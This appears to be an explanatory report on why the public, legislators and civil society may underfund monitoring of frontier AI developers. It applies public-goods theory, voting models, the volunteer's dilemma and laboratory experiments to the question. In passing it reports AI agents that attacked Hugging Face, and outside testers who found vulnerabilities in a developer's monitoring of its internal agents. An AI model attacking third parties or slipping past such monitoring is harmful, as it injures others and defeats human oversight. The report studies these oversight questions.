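# Free-riding and collective monitoring of frontier AI developers by the public, legislators and civil society

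## What is there to learn about frontier AI developers, and why can people free-ride on it?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. Monitoring them means finding out what they do and how risky their systems are, and checking what they say about both. This work takes money and skill, but once someone publishes the findings, anyone can use them without paying. Economic theory predicts that people underfund goods of this kind because they wait for others to pay. This may or may not hold for knowledge about AI companies. If it does, one possible answer is for large coalitions to share the work, since their members don't each need to run their own tests.

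Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, so a company that stops improving its systems can cease to be a frontier developer. Three groups outside these companies have reason to watch them. Members of the public are affected by the systems, and they vote and buy subscriptions. Legislators write the rules. Civil-society groups (charities, research institutes, professional bodies, campaigners) read what the companies publish, sometimes test the products, and raise complaints.

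### What outsiders could know

An outsider might want to learn what a developer's models can do, how well its safeguards stop misuse and malfunction, what has gone wrong, which models the company uses only internally, and whether it has kept its promises. How hard each is to learn depends on who holds the evidence.

| What there is to know | What anyone can read | What takes paid testing | What only the developer can reveal |
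|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores that the developer publishes at release | How the released model does on an independent test | Unpublished scores; versions with the safeguards off |
| Safeguards | The developer's description of them | Whether skilled testers can get past them | Internal monitoring and the results of internal attacks on it |
| Incidents | Press coverage and public databases | Whether a reported failure recurs | Near misses, and failures that nobody outside noticed |
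| Models used only inside the company | Occasional mentions in company posts | Nothing, unless the developer grants access | Which models exist, what they do, who checks their work |
| Promises kept | The text of the promise | Whether the released model behaves as promised | Whether staff followed the procedure |

Readers can get published material almost for free, but somebody has to collect and compare it. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) spent a year scoring 13 AI companies, not all of them at the frontier, on how much they disclose. The average was 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be because the team rewrote its indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some of the fall is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had published the computing power used for its model in 2024 and no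 longer did in 2025. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the effects of that use. They published many evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them.

Testing a released model needs no inside access, since a research group can query it through the same paid interface as any customer. The expense is in paying people to write the tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, as something that becomes less useful over time. A question distinguishes between two models only if its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do. As models improve, they all solve the easier questions, and leaked answers spoil others. Replacements have to be harder, and fewer experts can write them. In data from micro1,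 a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation work, people on the most difficult tasks with the scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. These figures come from a company that sells this labour. They are some evidence that good testers are expensive, but not evidence about who free-rides on whose spending.

Customer access is also limited because, when a released model refuses a dangerous request, testers may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked the answer. They can find out by testing a version with few safeguards, but only the developer can supply one.

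*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which Google DeepMind staff co-wrote, gives the fullest inventory of the information that stays with developers. It sorts this information under three headings. Development and deployment covers current and upcoming training runs, the methods and data behind them, and planned uses. Risks and harms covers safety test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, incidents, and near misses in which no harm followed. Mitigations covers technical safeguards, security standards and internal review, including occasions when the review failed or staff skipped it. The near misses matter because outside records leave them out. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 2,000 reports by 2024, all about harms that had already happened. A near miss has no victim to report it, whereas a serious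 incident can become public through its victim. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack that OpenAI later traced to its own agents.

Kolt and colleagues propose sharing development details only with governments, and information on risks and mitigations with governments, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. The government recipients they name are executive bodies, such as the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The proposal does not list voters or legislatures as recipients, so most people would still learn of a near miss second-hand.

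Outsiders have the most trouble learning about models that a company runs only for its own staff. A released product generates user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors even without the developer's cooperation, but an in-house model generates none of these, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Outsiders may not even know that it exists. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, while a fifth expected public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether developers test internal models as they test released ones. Practice varies, and Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, according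 to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. That paper's list of what outsiders should learn includes how long internal models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

The law now requires developers to give governments some of this information. By Kwon and Casper's reading in January 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act oblige developers to file quarterly risk summaries on internal use, and to report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The summaries are confidential and omit the underlying test data, and neither law sets up independent verification. Outsiders can look more closely when a developer invites them. Charnock and colleagues report that a staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent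 three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had to consent to this, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who grant such access can substantially influence its timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes.

### Why one group's payment serves all the others

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and its providers cannot easily exclude people who have not paid. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, distinguishes public goods from three other kinds. An oil reserve is a private good, because using it leaves less for others and its owners can fence it off. Ocean fish are a common good, because they can run out but nobody can fence them off. A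 satellite network is a club good, because it can serve many people at once but its operator can cut off non-payers. A stable climate is a public good, because it doesn't run out with use and nobody can be excluded from it.

Blomquist and colleagues classify different layers of AI safety as different kinds of economic good. Protection from an AI catastrophe reaches everyone, and knowledge of how to make systems safe spreads even where patents or secrecy delay it. But computing power, research money and specialists are scarce, and a state may hoard safety techniques that also make its systems more capable. Monitoring can be divided in a similar way. An expert tester can spend a given hour on only one project, but any number of people can read the finished test report. The report is a club good while its owner can keep it secret or sell it to subscribers, and it becomes a public good once it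 is published.

How much of such a good should a society buy? Paul Samuelson gave the standard answer in a 1954 article, *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*. Write MB₁(q) for what one more unit is worth to the first person when q units already exist, MB₂(q) for the second person, and so on through all n people, and MC(q) for what that unit costs. The efficient quantity satisfies

MB₁(q) + MB₂(q) + … + MBₙ(q) = MC(q).

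The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive this for two people, Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. Both enjoy all of it, so an extra unit of space is worth what Cecil would give up for it plus what Dorothy would, and the flat should grow until that sum falls to the cost of the next unit. A sandwich feeds only one of them, so only that person's valuation has to cover the price. If taxes pay for the good, Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, states that the rule holds provided that the taxes do not distort people's other choices.

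Suppose 2,000 groups each value an independent test of a new model at $500, and the test costs $200,000. Together they value it at $1 million, five times its cost, but no group would pay $200,000 alone for a $500 benefit. If they all split the bill, each pays $100 and comes out $400 ahead. A group that pays nothing while the other 1,999 cover the bill comes out $500 ahead. Leaving others to pay for a public good from which one benefits is called free-riding. If enough groups free-ride, the test never happens and none of them benefits. Free-riding is easier when there are many groups, because hardly anyone notices one missing $100 contribution.

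Samuelson's condition also determines how many tests to run. Suppose a second test of the same model would be worth a further $150 to each group, and a third $60. The second should go ahead because its total value of $300,000 exceeds its cost, but the third would be worth only $120,000 in total, which is less than it costs. The efficient number is therefore two, while groups acting alone buy none. This gap is under-investment, which means spending less on information than its total benefit to everyone would justify.

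Esposito and Zhang use the same logic in their model of benchmarks. A planner who counted everyone's benefit would spend until the last dollar produced a dollar of social value. A private producer keeps only a fraction α of that value, so it stops sooner, when α times the marginal value equals the marginal cost. In the illustration, a lone group's α is $500 divided by $1 million, or 0.0005. A company that sells its test results, or wins clients through them, keeps much more of the value and would under-invest less, and a foundation that valued the test at over $200,000 would buy it. Under-investment follows algebraically from the model's assumption that α is below one, and the paper does not test this prediction against what producers actually spend.

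### Two other problems that look the same from outside

Thin public knowledge of AI developers can have causes that have nothing to do with readers and donors waiting for one another.

Developers can free-ride on each other. A company that publishes a safety technique or an honest account of a failure bears the burden alone, while its rivals share the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues expect both companies and states to spend too little on safety for this reason. Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule, under which a developer receives others' reports on risks and mitigations only if it files its own. The reports would then be a club good, not free to every rival. The rule might get companies to share more, but it would not change a charity's reasons for paying or not paying for a test.

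Developers also keep secrets. Kolt and colleagues list several reasons: rivals could exploit the details, admitting a failure damages the company's reputation and may invite lawsuits, and no firm wants to expose itself while its competitors stay silent. A duty to disclose test results could even discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Some secrecy also protects the public, since a precise account of how a safeguard works helps people who want to defeat it. The harm from such misuse counts as a cost in Samuelson's condition, so publishing everything would be inefficient.

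Secrecy would remain a problem even if no group free-rode. If the 2,000 groups in the illustration contributed the full $1 million, they could pay for five tests of the released model, but they still could not test a model that runs only on the company's own machines if the company refused. They could spend the money campaigning for a law that compels disclosure, but groups could free-ride on that campaign too, because the law would benefit every group whether or not it helped pay.

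### What would count as evidence

Under-investment in knowledge about frontier AI means that nobody produced a piece of information although its total value to everyone exceeded its full cost. Public ignorance does not establish this, because people may have little use for the knowledge, or it may cost more than it is worth. Costs are easier to measure than value, because testers bill for their work. Asking people how much they value the information is unreliable. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's 1954 point that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about how much he wants a collective good. People who expect to be charged in proportion to their answer will understate the value, while those who expect no charge can name any figure. Better evidence would come from real payments, or from decisions that changed once the information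 arrived, such as a purchase that an agency cancelled or a clause that a legislature rewrote.

Showing that free-riding causes the shortfall takes more evidence, because lack of interest, lack of skill and secrecy would all leave the same gap. If free-riding is the cause, groups that expect someone else to fund a test should cut their own contributions, and should raise them when their money counts only if enough others also pay. Restricting the report to those who paid should bring in money from groups that had declined before. Groups with more at stake should pay more than their share. If contributions stay flat under all of these changes, free-riding is probably not what keeps them low. If a good report is already public and people still do not read it, the obstacle is the time it takes to read, which pooling the cost of tests will not reduce. Nobody appears to have published a study testing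 these predictions on information about frontier AI.

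## Does free-riding make large groups learn too little?

In economists' models of this question, people learn for one of two purposes. One is to vote, which requires many people to know something because one well-informed person is of little use. The other is to find a single fact, such as a way past an AI model's safeguards, that helps everyone once someone publishes it. Free-riding can damage both kinds of learning, but how badly depends on easily overlooked details of how much effort learning takes.

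### Why a voter might not bother

The economist Anthony Downs described the voter's problem in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). To vote well, a citizen has to find out what the candidates propose, what would happen if they did it, and who was to blame for what went wrong last time. This takes hours, but voting better matters only if her vote changes the result. Economists call the probability that one person's vote or action changes the outcome her pivotality. If electing the candidate with the better AI policy is worth $1,000 to her and her pivotality is one in a million, knowing for certain which candidate that is would be worth less than a tenth of a cent. Her ignorance is rational if she stays uninformed because her influence on the outcome is too small to justify the effort of learning.

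An informed electorate is also a public good. A voter benefits from it without studying the issues herself if everyone else has studied them, and she can't create it alone if no one else has. Downs concluded that the voter "refuses to get enough information to discover his true views", and that elections therefore fail to reflect what people would want if they knew more.

The tenth of a cent is only the voter's own gain. If the better policy were worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people and she cared about all of them equally, she would multiply one in a million by $100 billion and get $100,000. Several economists and philosophers have defended voting this way. Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, answers with an argument from the philosophers Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman that the calculation works only for the few people who already know enough to vote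 well. This reply is more convincing about voting than about studying, because $100,000 would justify months of study if study made her vote better. Rational ignorance therefore depends on most voters caring little about strangers. Feddersen and Sandroni (2006), in *Ethical Voters and Costly Information Acquisition*, drop that assumption and use ethical motives to explain why anyone acquires political information at all.

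Mancur Olson extended the problem from electorates to every group with a shared interest. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that large groups fall further short of the efficient amount of a collective good than small groups do, because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit and her failure to contribute is harder to notice. Olson's remedy was the selective incentive, a private benefit that only contributors receive. Medical associations, for example, attracted members with journals and help in malpractice suits, and could then lobby for the whole profession. A group that monitors AI developers could sell training courses to its members and use the income to fund tests whose results are open to everyone.

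Bryan Caplan applied Downs's reasoning to what people believe. A driver who wrongly thinks her brakes are sound can get hurt, but a voter who wrongly thinks tariffs make everyone richer loses almost nothing by it, because her vote almost never changes the policy. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Caplan argued that voters are therefore free to believe whatever feels best, which he called rational irrationality. Similarly, somebody with no job or savings tied to AI loses very little by overestimating or underestimating its dangers, so her view may depend on whether it suits her politics or makes her look clever. An investor in Nvidia gets a small reward for dismissing the danger, which is enough to sway her when she gains almost nothing from being right. The head of an AI company is in a different position, because his decisions could change the outcome. This argument only describes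 incentives and is not, on its own, evidence of what people believe.

### Do people choose to be ignorant?

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, thinks Downs's account gets voters wrong. If people don't study because one vote hardly matters, they shouldn't go to the polls either, yet millions do. The legal scholar Ilya Somin answers that voting takes so little time and effort that even a tiny chance of a large benefit justifies it, while studying takes too much. In Cato Unbound's *Three Concluding Points on Rational Ignorance*, Friedman replies that a voter who expects a benefit from her candidate must believe she can tell the candidates apart. Otherwise she might as well vote at random. So she cannot have deliberately learned less than she thinks she needs. Friedman thinks people stay ignorant because they believe the world is simple and the few facts they have are enough.

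Gibbons calls this kind of ignorance radical, because people who have it don't know what they are missing. He notes, as some evidence for Friedman's account, that most people who decline to register to vote do not give the weakness of a single vote as their reason. But he argues that the two accounts are compatible. Someone who would rather watch football than read a party programme is choosing rationally, given what she likes, even if she has never thought about the odds of a tied election. Incentives can also shape people's habits without anyone noticing, which makes the resulting ignorance both rational and unwitting.

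Gibbons conjectures that people tend to skip basic facts knowingly, because they hear them mentioned, but don't know that other material exists. If that is right, a person may knowingly ignore the safety report for a chatbot she uses every day, and have no idea that its developer runs other models it has not released. Some of Friedman's allies infer that incentives cannot cure the second kind of ignorance, called radical ignorance, because people don't know what to look for. Gibbons disagrees, and expects the complexity of the information to matter more than the type of ignorance.

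### How barely informed voters can still choose well

In Martinelli's model, the majority may be nearly certain to choose well even though each voter learns almost nothing (*Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, working paper 2003, journal article 2006). Downs's conclusion about elections therefore does not follow, even if he was right about individual voters.

In a simplified version, an odd number of voters, 2n + 1, choose between two candidates. One candidate is better for all of them, and before studying, they think each is equally likely to be the better one. With effort C(x), a voter can raise her chance of identifying the better candidate from ½ to ½ + x, so she is always right at x = ½. Electing the better candidate is worth r to her.

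Her vote changes the result only if the other 2n voters split evenly, which happens with probability P. If she raises her accuracy by a small amount, the better candidate's chance of winning rises by P times that amount. The extra study costs her C′(x) per unit of accuracy, where C′(x) is the marginal cost at x. She keeps studying until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which is where

P × r = C′(x).

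P depends on what the others do. If each of them is right with probability ½ + x, then

P = [(2n)! / (n! × n!)] × (¼ − x²)ⁿ.

The term in square brackets is the number of ways 2n votes can split evenly, and the rest is the probability of each way. As the others learn more, the better candidate's expected lead grows and P shrinks, so their study reduces the return on hers, which is how free-riding works in the model. With 101 voters who all toss coins, P is 8 percent. If C(x) = x³ and r = 1, Martinelli calculates that each of the 101 voters studies enough to be right 58 percent of the time, which lowers P to 2 percent.

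P, the chance that one vote decides the outcome, also shrinks as the electorate grows. If nobody studies, it is about 2.5 percent with 1,001 voters and 0.08 percent with a million. Voters in a large electorate therefore learn very little, as Downs expected. Whether the majority still chooses well depends on how much effort the first bit of learning takes.

Suppose that even the first bit of learning costs something, so that C′(0) is above zero. A voter may, for example, have to learn what an AI evaluation is before any news about one helps her. As the electorate grows, P × r eventually falls below C′(0) and everyone stops learning. If nobody studies in an electorate of about 640,000 people, P is one in a thousand. A voter to whom the right result is worth $1,000 would then pay no more than one cent for a percentage point of accuracy. If it costs every voter two cents, nobody learns and the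 right result has only a 50% chance.

If the first bit of information takes almost no effort to acquire, every voter acquires a little. The better candidate's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters times x, while random swings grow only with the square root of the number of voters. Individual accuracy can therefore fall as the electorate grows without making the better candidate less likely to win, provided that x falls more slowly than one over the square root of the number of voters. The table compares three cost functions, all with r = 1. Martinelli worked out the results for majorities under x² and x³, and the rest of the table follows from his model.

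| Cost of accuracy | Price of the first bit | One voter is right (1,001 voters) | The majority is right (1,001 voters) | The majority is right (very large electorate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(x) = x | Above zero | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C(x) = x² | Zero, then climbs steadily | 51% | 74% | 74% |
| C(x) = x³ | Zero, and stays near zero for a while | 53% | 98% | Approaches 100% |

Voters still free-ride in the second case, and they would all be better off if everyone agreed to study somewhat more. In the third case, the loss from free-riding disappears as the electorate grows. Under both x² and x³, a person deciding alone would learn everything, because her vote would certainly decide the outcome. The table also weakens Friedman's objection, because a voter who is 53 percent likely to be right has a reason to vote for the candidate she prefers but no reason to study further.

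In Martinelli's model, voters make their mistakes independently, so the mistakes mostly cancel out. If all 1,001 voters relied on the same article, and the article had a 53 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right 53 percent of the time instead of 98. The comfortable beliefs Caplan describes are worse still, because a false belief that most voters share makes the wrong result more certain as the electorate grows. Martinelli acknowledges that a different model is needed for voters who talk to one another or use the same sources. Much of what outsiders know about frontier developers comes from the developers' own publications, so outsiders' errors are probably far from independent. Martinelli's model also implies that large elections are nearly always close. Where one party wins by a landslide, P is much smaller, and voters have less reason to learn anything.

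Heese's *On Political Information and Culture* found a further weakness in the free-riding argument, which is that over some range, a voter's own learning becomes more valuable as more people study. Suppose that voters lean towards candidate A before studying, and that those who don't study vote for A. If few people study, the uninformed votes elect A even when candidate B is better, so one more informed vote rarely matters. If more people study, the race is closer when B is better, and a single vote is more likely to decide it.

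The result is two equilibria, even though learning takes the same effort in both. In a large electorate, the majority almost always chooses well in one, while A wins regardless in the other. Both exist even if the first bit of learning takes arbitrarily little effort, and Heese finds both in an example with only 21 voters. Making information easy to get therefore does not guarantee a good choice. Heese suggests that campaigns that only hand out facts may achieve little if people still expect everyone else to stay uninformed.

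### When one discovery is enough

Suppose that a developer's new safety report leaves out a test that last year's report included. Any of N groups could notice this by comparing the two reports. The comparison costs the group that makes it c, say $1,000 of staff time, and once published it is worth b, say $10,000, to every group. Each group would do the work if it knew that nobody else would, but each prefers that another group does it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game and connects it with the diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to leave helping to one another.

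The groups would do best if one of them made the comparison and the rest knew that it would. But there are N ways to arrange this, one for each possible volunteer, and nothing in the game picks one out. If the groups are alike and cannot agree on a volunteer, the equilibrium that treats them all the same has each one acting with some probability p. At that p a group must be indifferent between acting and waiting, because if it preferred one of them it would always do that. A group that acts gets b − c for certain. A group that waits gets b unless the other N − 1 groups all wait too. So

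b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)],

which simplifies to (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b. The probability that all N groups wait is (1 − p)^N, and therefore

probability that nobody acts = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

With c/b = 0.1, as in the example, the formula gives these results:

| Number of groups | Each group acts with probability | Nobody acts | Two or more act | Average number that act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 81% | 1.8 |
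| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 70% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 67% | 2.3 |

Among 100 groups, nobody notices the missing test about one time in ten, and at least two groups do the same work two times in three. Goeree, Holt and Smith point out in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* that the chance that nobody notices keeps rising with the number of groups. This agrees with Olson that larger groups do worse, but the chance never exceeds c/b.

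In this example, the groups lose far more from nobody making the comparison than from several groups repeating it. If exactly one of the 100 groups made the comparison, together they would gain $999,000. In the equilibrium they gain $900,000 on average, the same as if all of them made it every time. Of the $99,000 they lose, about $97,700 comes from the times when nobody looks and only $1,300 from repeated work. Some of the repetition may be useful. If a reader overlooks the missing test 30 percent of the time, a second independent reader raises the chance of catching it from 70 to 91 percent.

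The gloomy result about large groups depends on every player wanting someone else to do the job. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) adds enthusiasts, who enjoy being the one who helps. If that enjoyment is worth at least c to them, they act at once, whatever they expect others to do. In the paper's laboratory experiments, between 15 and 36 percent of subjects behaved this way, depending on the cost and on whether helpers received public credit. If 15 percent of monitoring groups were enthusiasts, a random selection of 20 groups would include none 4 percent of the time, and a selection of 50 almost never, so a larger population would do better. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I’ll do it*, also found that real groups, some with about 100 members, do not follow the equilibrium. Bergstrom and colleagues note that enthusiasts solve the problem only where a few people are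 enough. They could therefore find a missing test but could not inform an electorate.

### How a few specialists come to inform everyone else

Unlike comparing two documents, which somebody either does or doesn't do, testing a model can be shallow or thorough. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the term "best-shot" for public goods whose benefit to everyone depends only on the largest single contribution. Many tests of safeguards are roughly like this, since ten groups that each spend a day on the easy attacks will not find what one skilled team finds in a month. Concentrating the work in the most capable team is then efficient, but if that team pays for the work itself, it will under-invest because it counts only its own benefit.

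In *The Law of the Few*, Galeotti and Goyal (2010) explain how such specialists could emerge from a group of identical people. They start from surveys of how news and advice spread, such as classic research on voting and shopping in which about 20 percent of 4,000 people were the main source of information for the rest. In their model, a person can gather information herself at a cost of c per unit, or link to someone else at a cost of k and use what that person has gathered. She values a total amount of information y at f(y), and each further unit is worth less to her than the one before. On her own, she would stop at the amount ŷ where the last unit is worth c, so f′(ŷ) = c.

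If a link costs less than gathering ŷ oneself, most people stop gathering, but the group as a whole still gathers exactly as much as one isolated person would, whatever its size. This holds in equilibria where everybody strictly prefers what she is doing to the alternatives. If one person finds it worthwhile to link to another, so does everyone else, because the link costs each of them the same k and gives them the same information. Everybody who gathers anything is therefore linked to all the others who gather, so they all see the same total, and none of them wants it to be above or below ŷ. A link is worth k only if the person at the other end gathers a substantial amount. This limits the number of specialists, so their share of the group shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If one person can gather information at a slightly lower cost than the others, the rest rely only on her.

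These specialists avoid duplication, but they still gather too little information. A specialist who counted everyone's benefit would keep gathering until n × f′(y) = c, which is Samuelson's condition for n identical people. In Galeotti and Goyal's example, where f(y) = ln(1 + y) and c = ½, a specialist gathers 1 unit, but the efficient amount is 2n − 1, or 199 units in a group of 100 people.

When people can also pass on what they heard from others, the model produces connectors, who gather little or no information themselves but link those who do with everybody else. A journalist who summarises test results is one example. *Acquiring Information through Peers* (Herskovic and Ramos, 2020) also derives a small core of sources among identical people, in a model where people care about what others do as well as about being right. Galeotti and Goyal assume that nobody in their network lies, refuses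 to share, or charges for information, though they later consider payments. Those assumptions are less suited to organisations that compete for grants or depend on developers for access than to friends who recommend films to each other.

### Which parts of AI monitoring fit these models

Elections fit Downs's account only loosely, because voters choose between candidates on dozens of issues at once. Even a voter whose ballot decides the race has no effect on AI policy unless the candidates differ on it, so her reason to learn about AI developers is weaker than the basic formula implies. The effort needed to learn the first bit of information also varies. Anybody who follows the news could learn with almost no effort that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, but judging whether a developer tested its agents properly takes technical knowledge that most voters would first have to acquire. Martinelli's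 result is therefore more encouraging for elections decided by visible incidents than for those decided by the quality of safety tests.

Consumers have better reasons to learn, at least about what affects them. Someone choosing a chatbot for her own use makes the decision alone, so it is worth her effort to find out whether it is accurate and what happens to her data. But she has little to gain from investigating whether the developer's next model could help someone build a weapon, because her subscription has no noticeable effect on that. An official who buys a system for a whole government department is closer to Martinelli's lone decision-maker, though she spends other people's money.

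The volunteer's dilemma fits checks that one group would be willing to make alone, such as comparing safety reports or tracking whether a company has kept a promise. It does not fit a $200,000 test that is worth only $500 to each group, because no group would pay for it alone. It could fit large funders, though. If two foundations each valued the test at $400,000, each would be willing to pay for it alone but would prefer that the other did. By the formula, there is a 25% chance that neither would pay.

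Testing organisations like METR resemble Galeotti and Goyal's specialists. Most civil-society groups run no tests of their own, but this is weak evidence of under-investment, because an efficient arrangement would also leave testing to specialists. There is too little testing if the specialists test only as much as they and their funders want for themselves, rather than as much as everyone together would want.

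Coverage of the whole industry is more like what Hirshleifer called a weakest-link good, which is only as good as the smallest contribution to it. An example is a sea wall around an island where each landowner maintains one stretch. If a disaster at any one developer could harm everyone, protection depends heavily on the developer that outsiders watch least. Another thorough test of a well-known company's model would add little, even if it were the best test anyone had run.

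## Do people free-ride on information in experiments and field trials?

In a laboratory, researchers can set the price of information, calculate its value to everyone and count who buys it. In three such experiments, students could pay for a clue before their group voted. They free-rode, but in two of the experiments the larger groups did so much less than the standard model predicts. Field trials in which citizens had to monitor road builders, clinics and politicians were less encouraging.

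### Paying for a clue before a vote

In *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017) recruited 368 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer assigned each group a red or a blue jar without revealing which, and the group had to name the colour by majority vote. If the group was right, every member earned 100 points, worth a dollar. Before voting, each member could pay to see one ball from the jar. In most sessions seven of the ten balls matched the jar, so a member who paid and voted for the colour of the ball they saw was right 70 percent of the time. Everybody had to vote, and the computer reshuffled the groups in each of the 25 rounds, which made it hard for members to take turns paying.

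The value of a ball to a member depends on how likely her vote is to decide the outcome. When it does, seeing a ball raises her chance of the right answer by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20 points to her. In a group of seven where the other six all guess, they split evenly 31 percent of the time, so the ball is worth about 6 points. She would pay 5 points for it but not 8. At a price of 8, nobody should buy, and the group should do no better than a coin toss. In a group of three where the other two have both bought, they disagree 42 percent of the time. A ball is then worth 8.4 points, so all three should buy at 8.

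The table compares these predictions with what the students did. The last column, calculated from the clue's accuracy, shows how often the group would have been right if every member had bought.

| Accuracy of the clue | Group size | Price in points | Should buy, by the model | Bought | Should be right, by the model | Was right | Right if all had bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 5 | 100% | 70% | 78% | 69% | 78% |
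| 70% | 3 | 8 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% | 78% |
| 70% | 3 | 25 | 0% | 27% | 50% | 56% | 78% |
| 70% | 7 | 5 | 67% | 77% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| 70% | 7 | 8 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% | 87% |
| 70% | 13 | 8 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% | 94% |
| 100% | 3 | 8 | 83% | 82% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 100% | 7 | 8 | 45% | 56% | 90% | 95% | 100% |

With 70 percent clues at a price of 8 points, the share of members who bought fell only from 58 percent in groups of three to 46 percent in groups of thirteen, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The model predicts a fall from 100 percent to zero. Also contrary to the model, the larger groups were right more often, because they had more clues between them.

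The students bought more information than the model predicted, but still too little. In a group of thirteen, even the thirteenth clue meets Samuelson's condition at a price of 8 points. If everybody had bought a clue, each member would have earned about 86 points after paying for it. The students earned about 72, compared with 50 if nobody had bought. They therefore lost roughly two-fifths of the potential gain to free-riding.

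*The curse of uninformed voting* (Großer and Seebauer, 2013) reports a similar game with 220 students in Cologne. A clue cost 25 points and was right 75 percent of the time, and a correct group decision paid each member 200 points. Each student played 30 rounds in which everyone had to vote and 30 in which members could abstain. Abstaining is the sensible choice for someone who hasn't bought a clue, because her guess may cancel the vote of someone who has.

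| Voting rule | Group size | Should buy, by the model | Bought | Should be right, by the model | Was right | Right if all had bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May abstain | 3 | 32% | 35% | 68% | 62% | 84% |
| May abstain | 7 | 13% | 27% | 66% | 66% | 93% |
| Must vote | 3 | 62% (or 0%) | 47% | 72% (or 50%) | 69% | 84% |
| Must vote | 7 | 0% | 38% | 50% | 69% | 93% |

Groups of seven again bought more clues than predicted. When voting was compulsory, groups of three bought fewer than they would in the better of their two equilibria. These figures come from the working paper. The 2016 journal version also reports that larger groups collected more clues in total and that all groups performed poorly.

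Großer and Seebauer calculated, but did not test, what would happen if one delegate in a group of seven always bought a clue and decided for everyone, with all seven sharing the cost. The group would be right 75 percent of the time, and each member would gain 46 points compared with everyone guessing. The real groups of seven did worse, gaining 25 points per member when they could abstain and 28 when they couldn't. Each member would have gained 61 points if all seven had bought a clue.

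### Why they bought more, or less, than predicted

Forgetting about the rest of the group doesn't fully explain why students bought too much. A student deciding alone would gain 20 points from a 70 percent clue, so she would buy it at 5 or 8 points but not at 25, yet 27 percent of the Pittsburgh students bought at 25. Bhattacharya and colleagues get a better fit from a model in which people dislike risk and make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more points. Where the prediction is that nobody buys, any mistake counts as buying too much, and where it is that everybody buys, any mistake counts as buying too little. Some of the buying that looks public-spirited in the larger groups may therefore be error.

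That matters for predictions about big groups. Großer and Seebauer fitted a similar model of mistakes to their data. It implies that in a group of 51 whose members could abstain, 14 percent would buy and the group would be right 91 percent of the time. They did not test this prediction in the laboratory. It also relies on people continuing to buy clues that aren't worth the price to them. People make that mistake easily when they only have to click a button on a screen, but hardly ever when they have to read a long safety report.

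Students free-rode much as predicted when the clue was certain. In Pittsburgh, the share who bought a perfect clue fell from 82 percent in groups of three to 56 percent in groups of seven. In these groups of seven, students were less likely to buy if more of the others had bought in the previous round, which is the behaviour that defines free-riding. The same test found no clear effect in groups of three with perfect clues, or in groups of seven with clues that were 70 percent accurate and priced at 5 points. Perhaps certainty makes the temptation easier to notice, because it is obvious that a few buyers are enough. In a group of seven, four informed votes guarantee the right answer. An average of 3.9 students bought the clue, but they could not coordinate, so some groups had too few informed members and 5 percent of decisions were wrong.

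In an experiment in Mexico City, students bought less information overall than predicted. *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2017) again used groups of three and seven, with a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Each student drew a private price for the clue, between zero and 10 percent of the prize, and could abstain from voting. Under majority rule, the model predicts that 56 percent of students buy in groups of three, which are then right 67 percent of the time, and 39 percent buy in groups of seven, which are right 71 percent of the time. When rejecting one of the options requires unanimity, it predicts that at most 46 percent buy in groups of three and 25 percent in groups of seven. Students did buy less under unanimity than under majority rule, but many voted without buying a clue.

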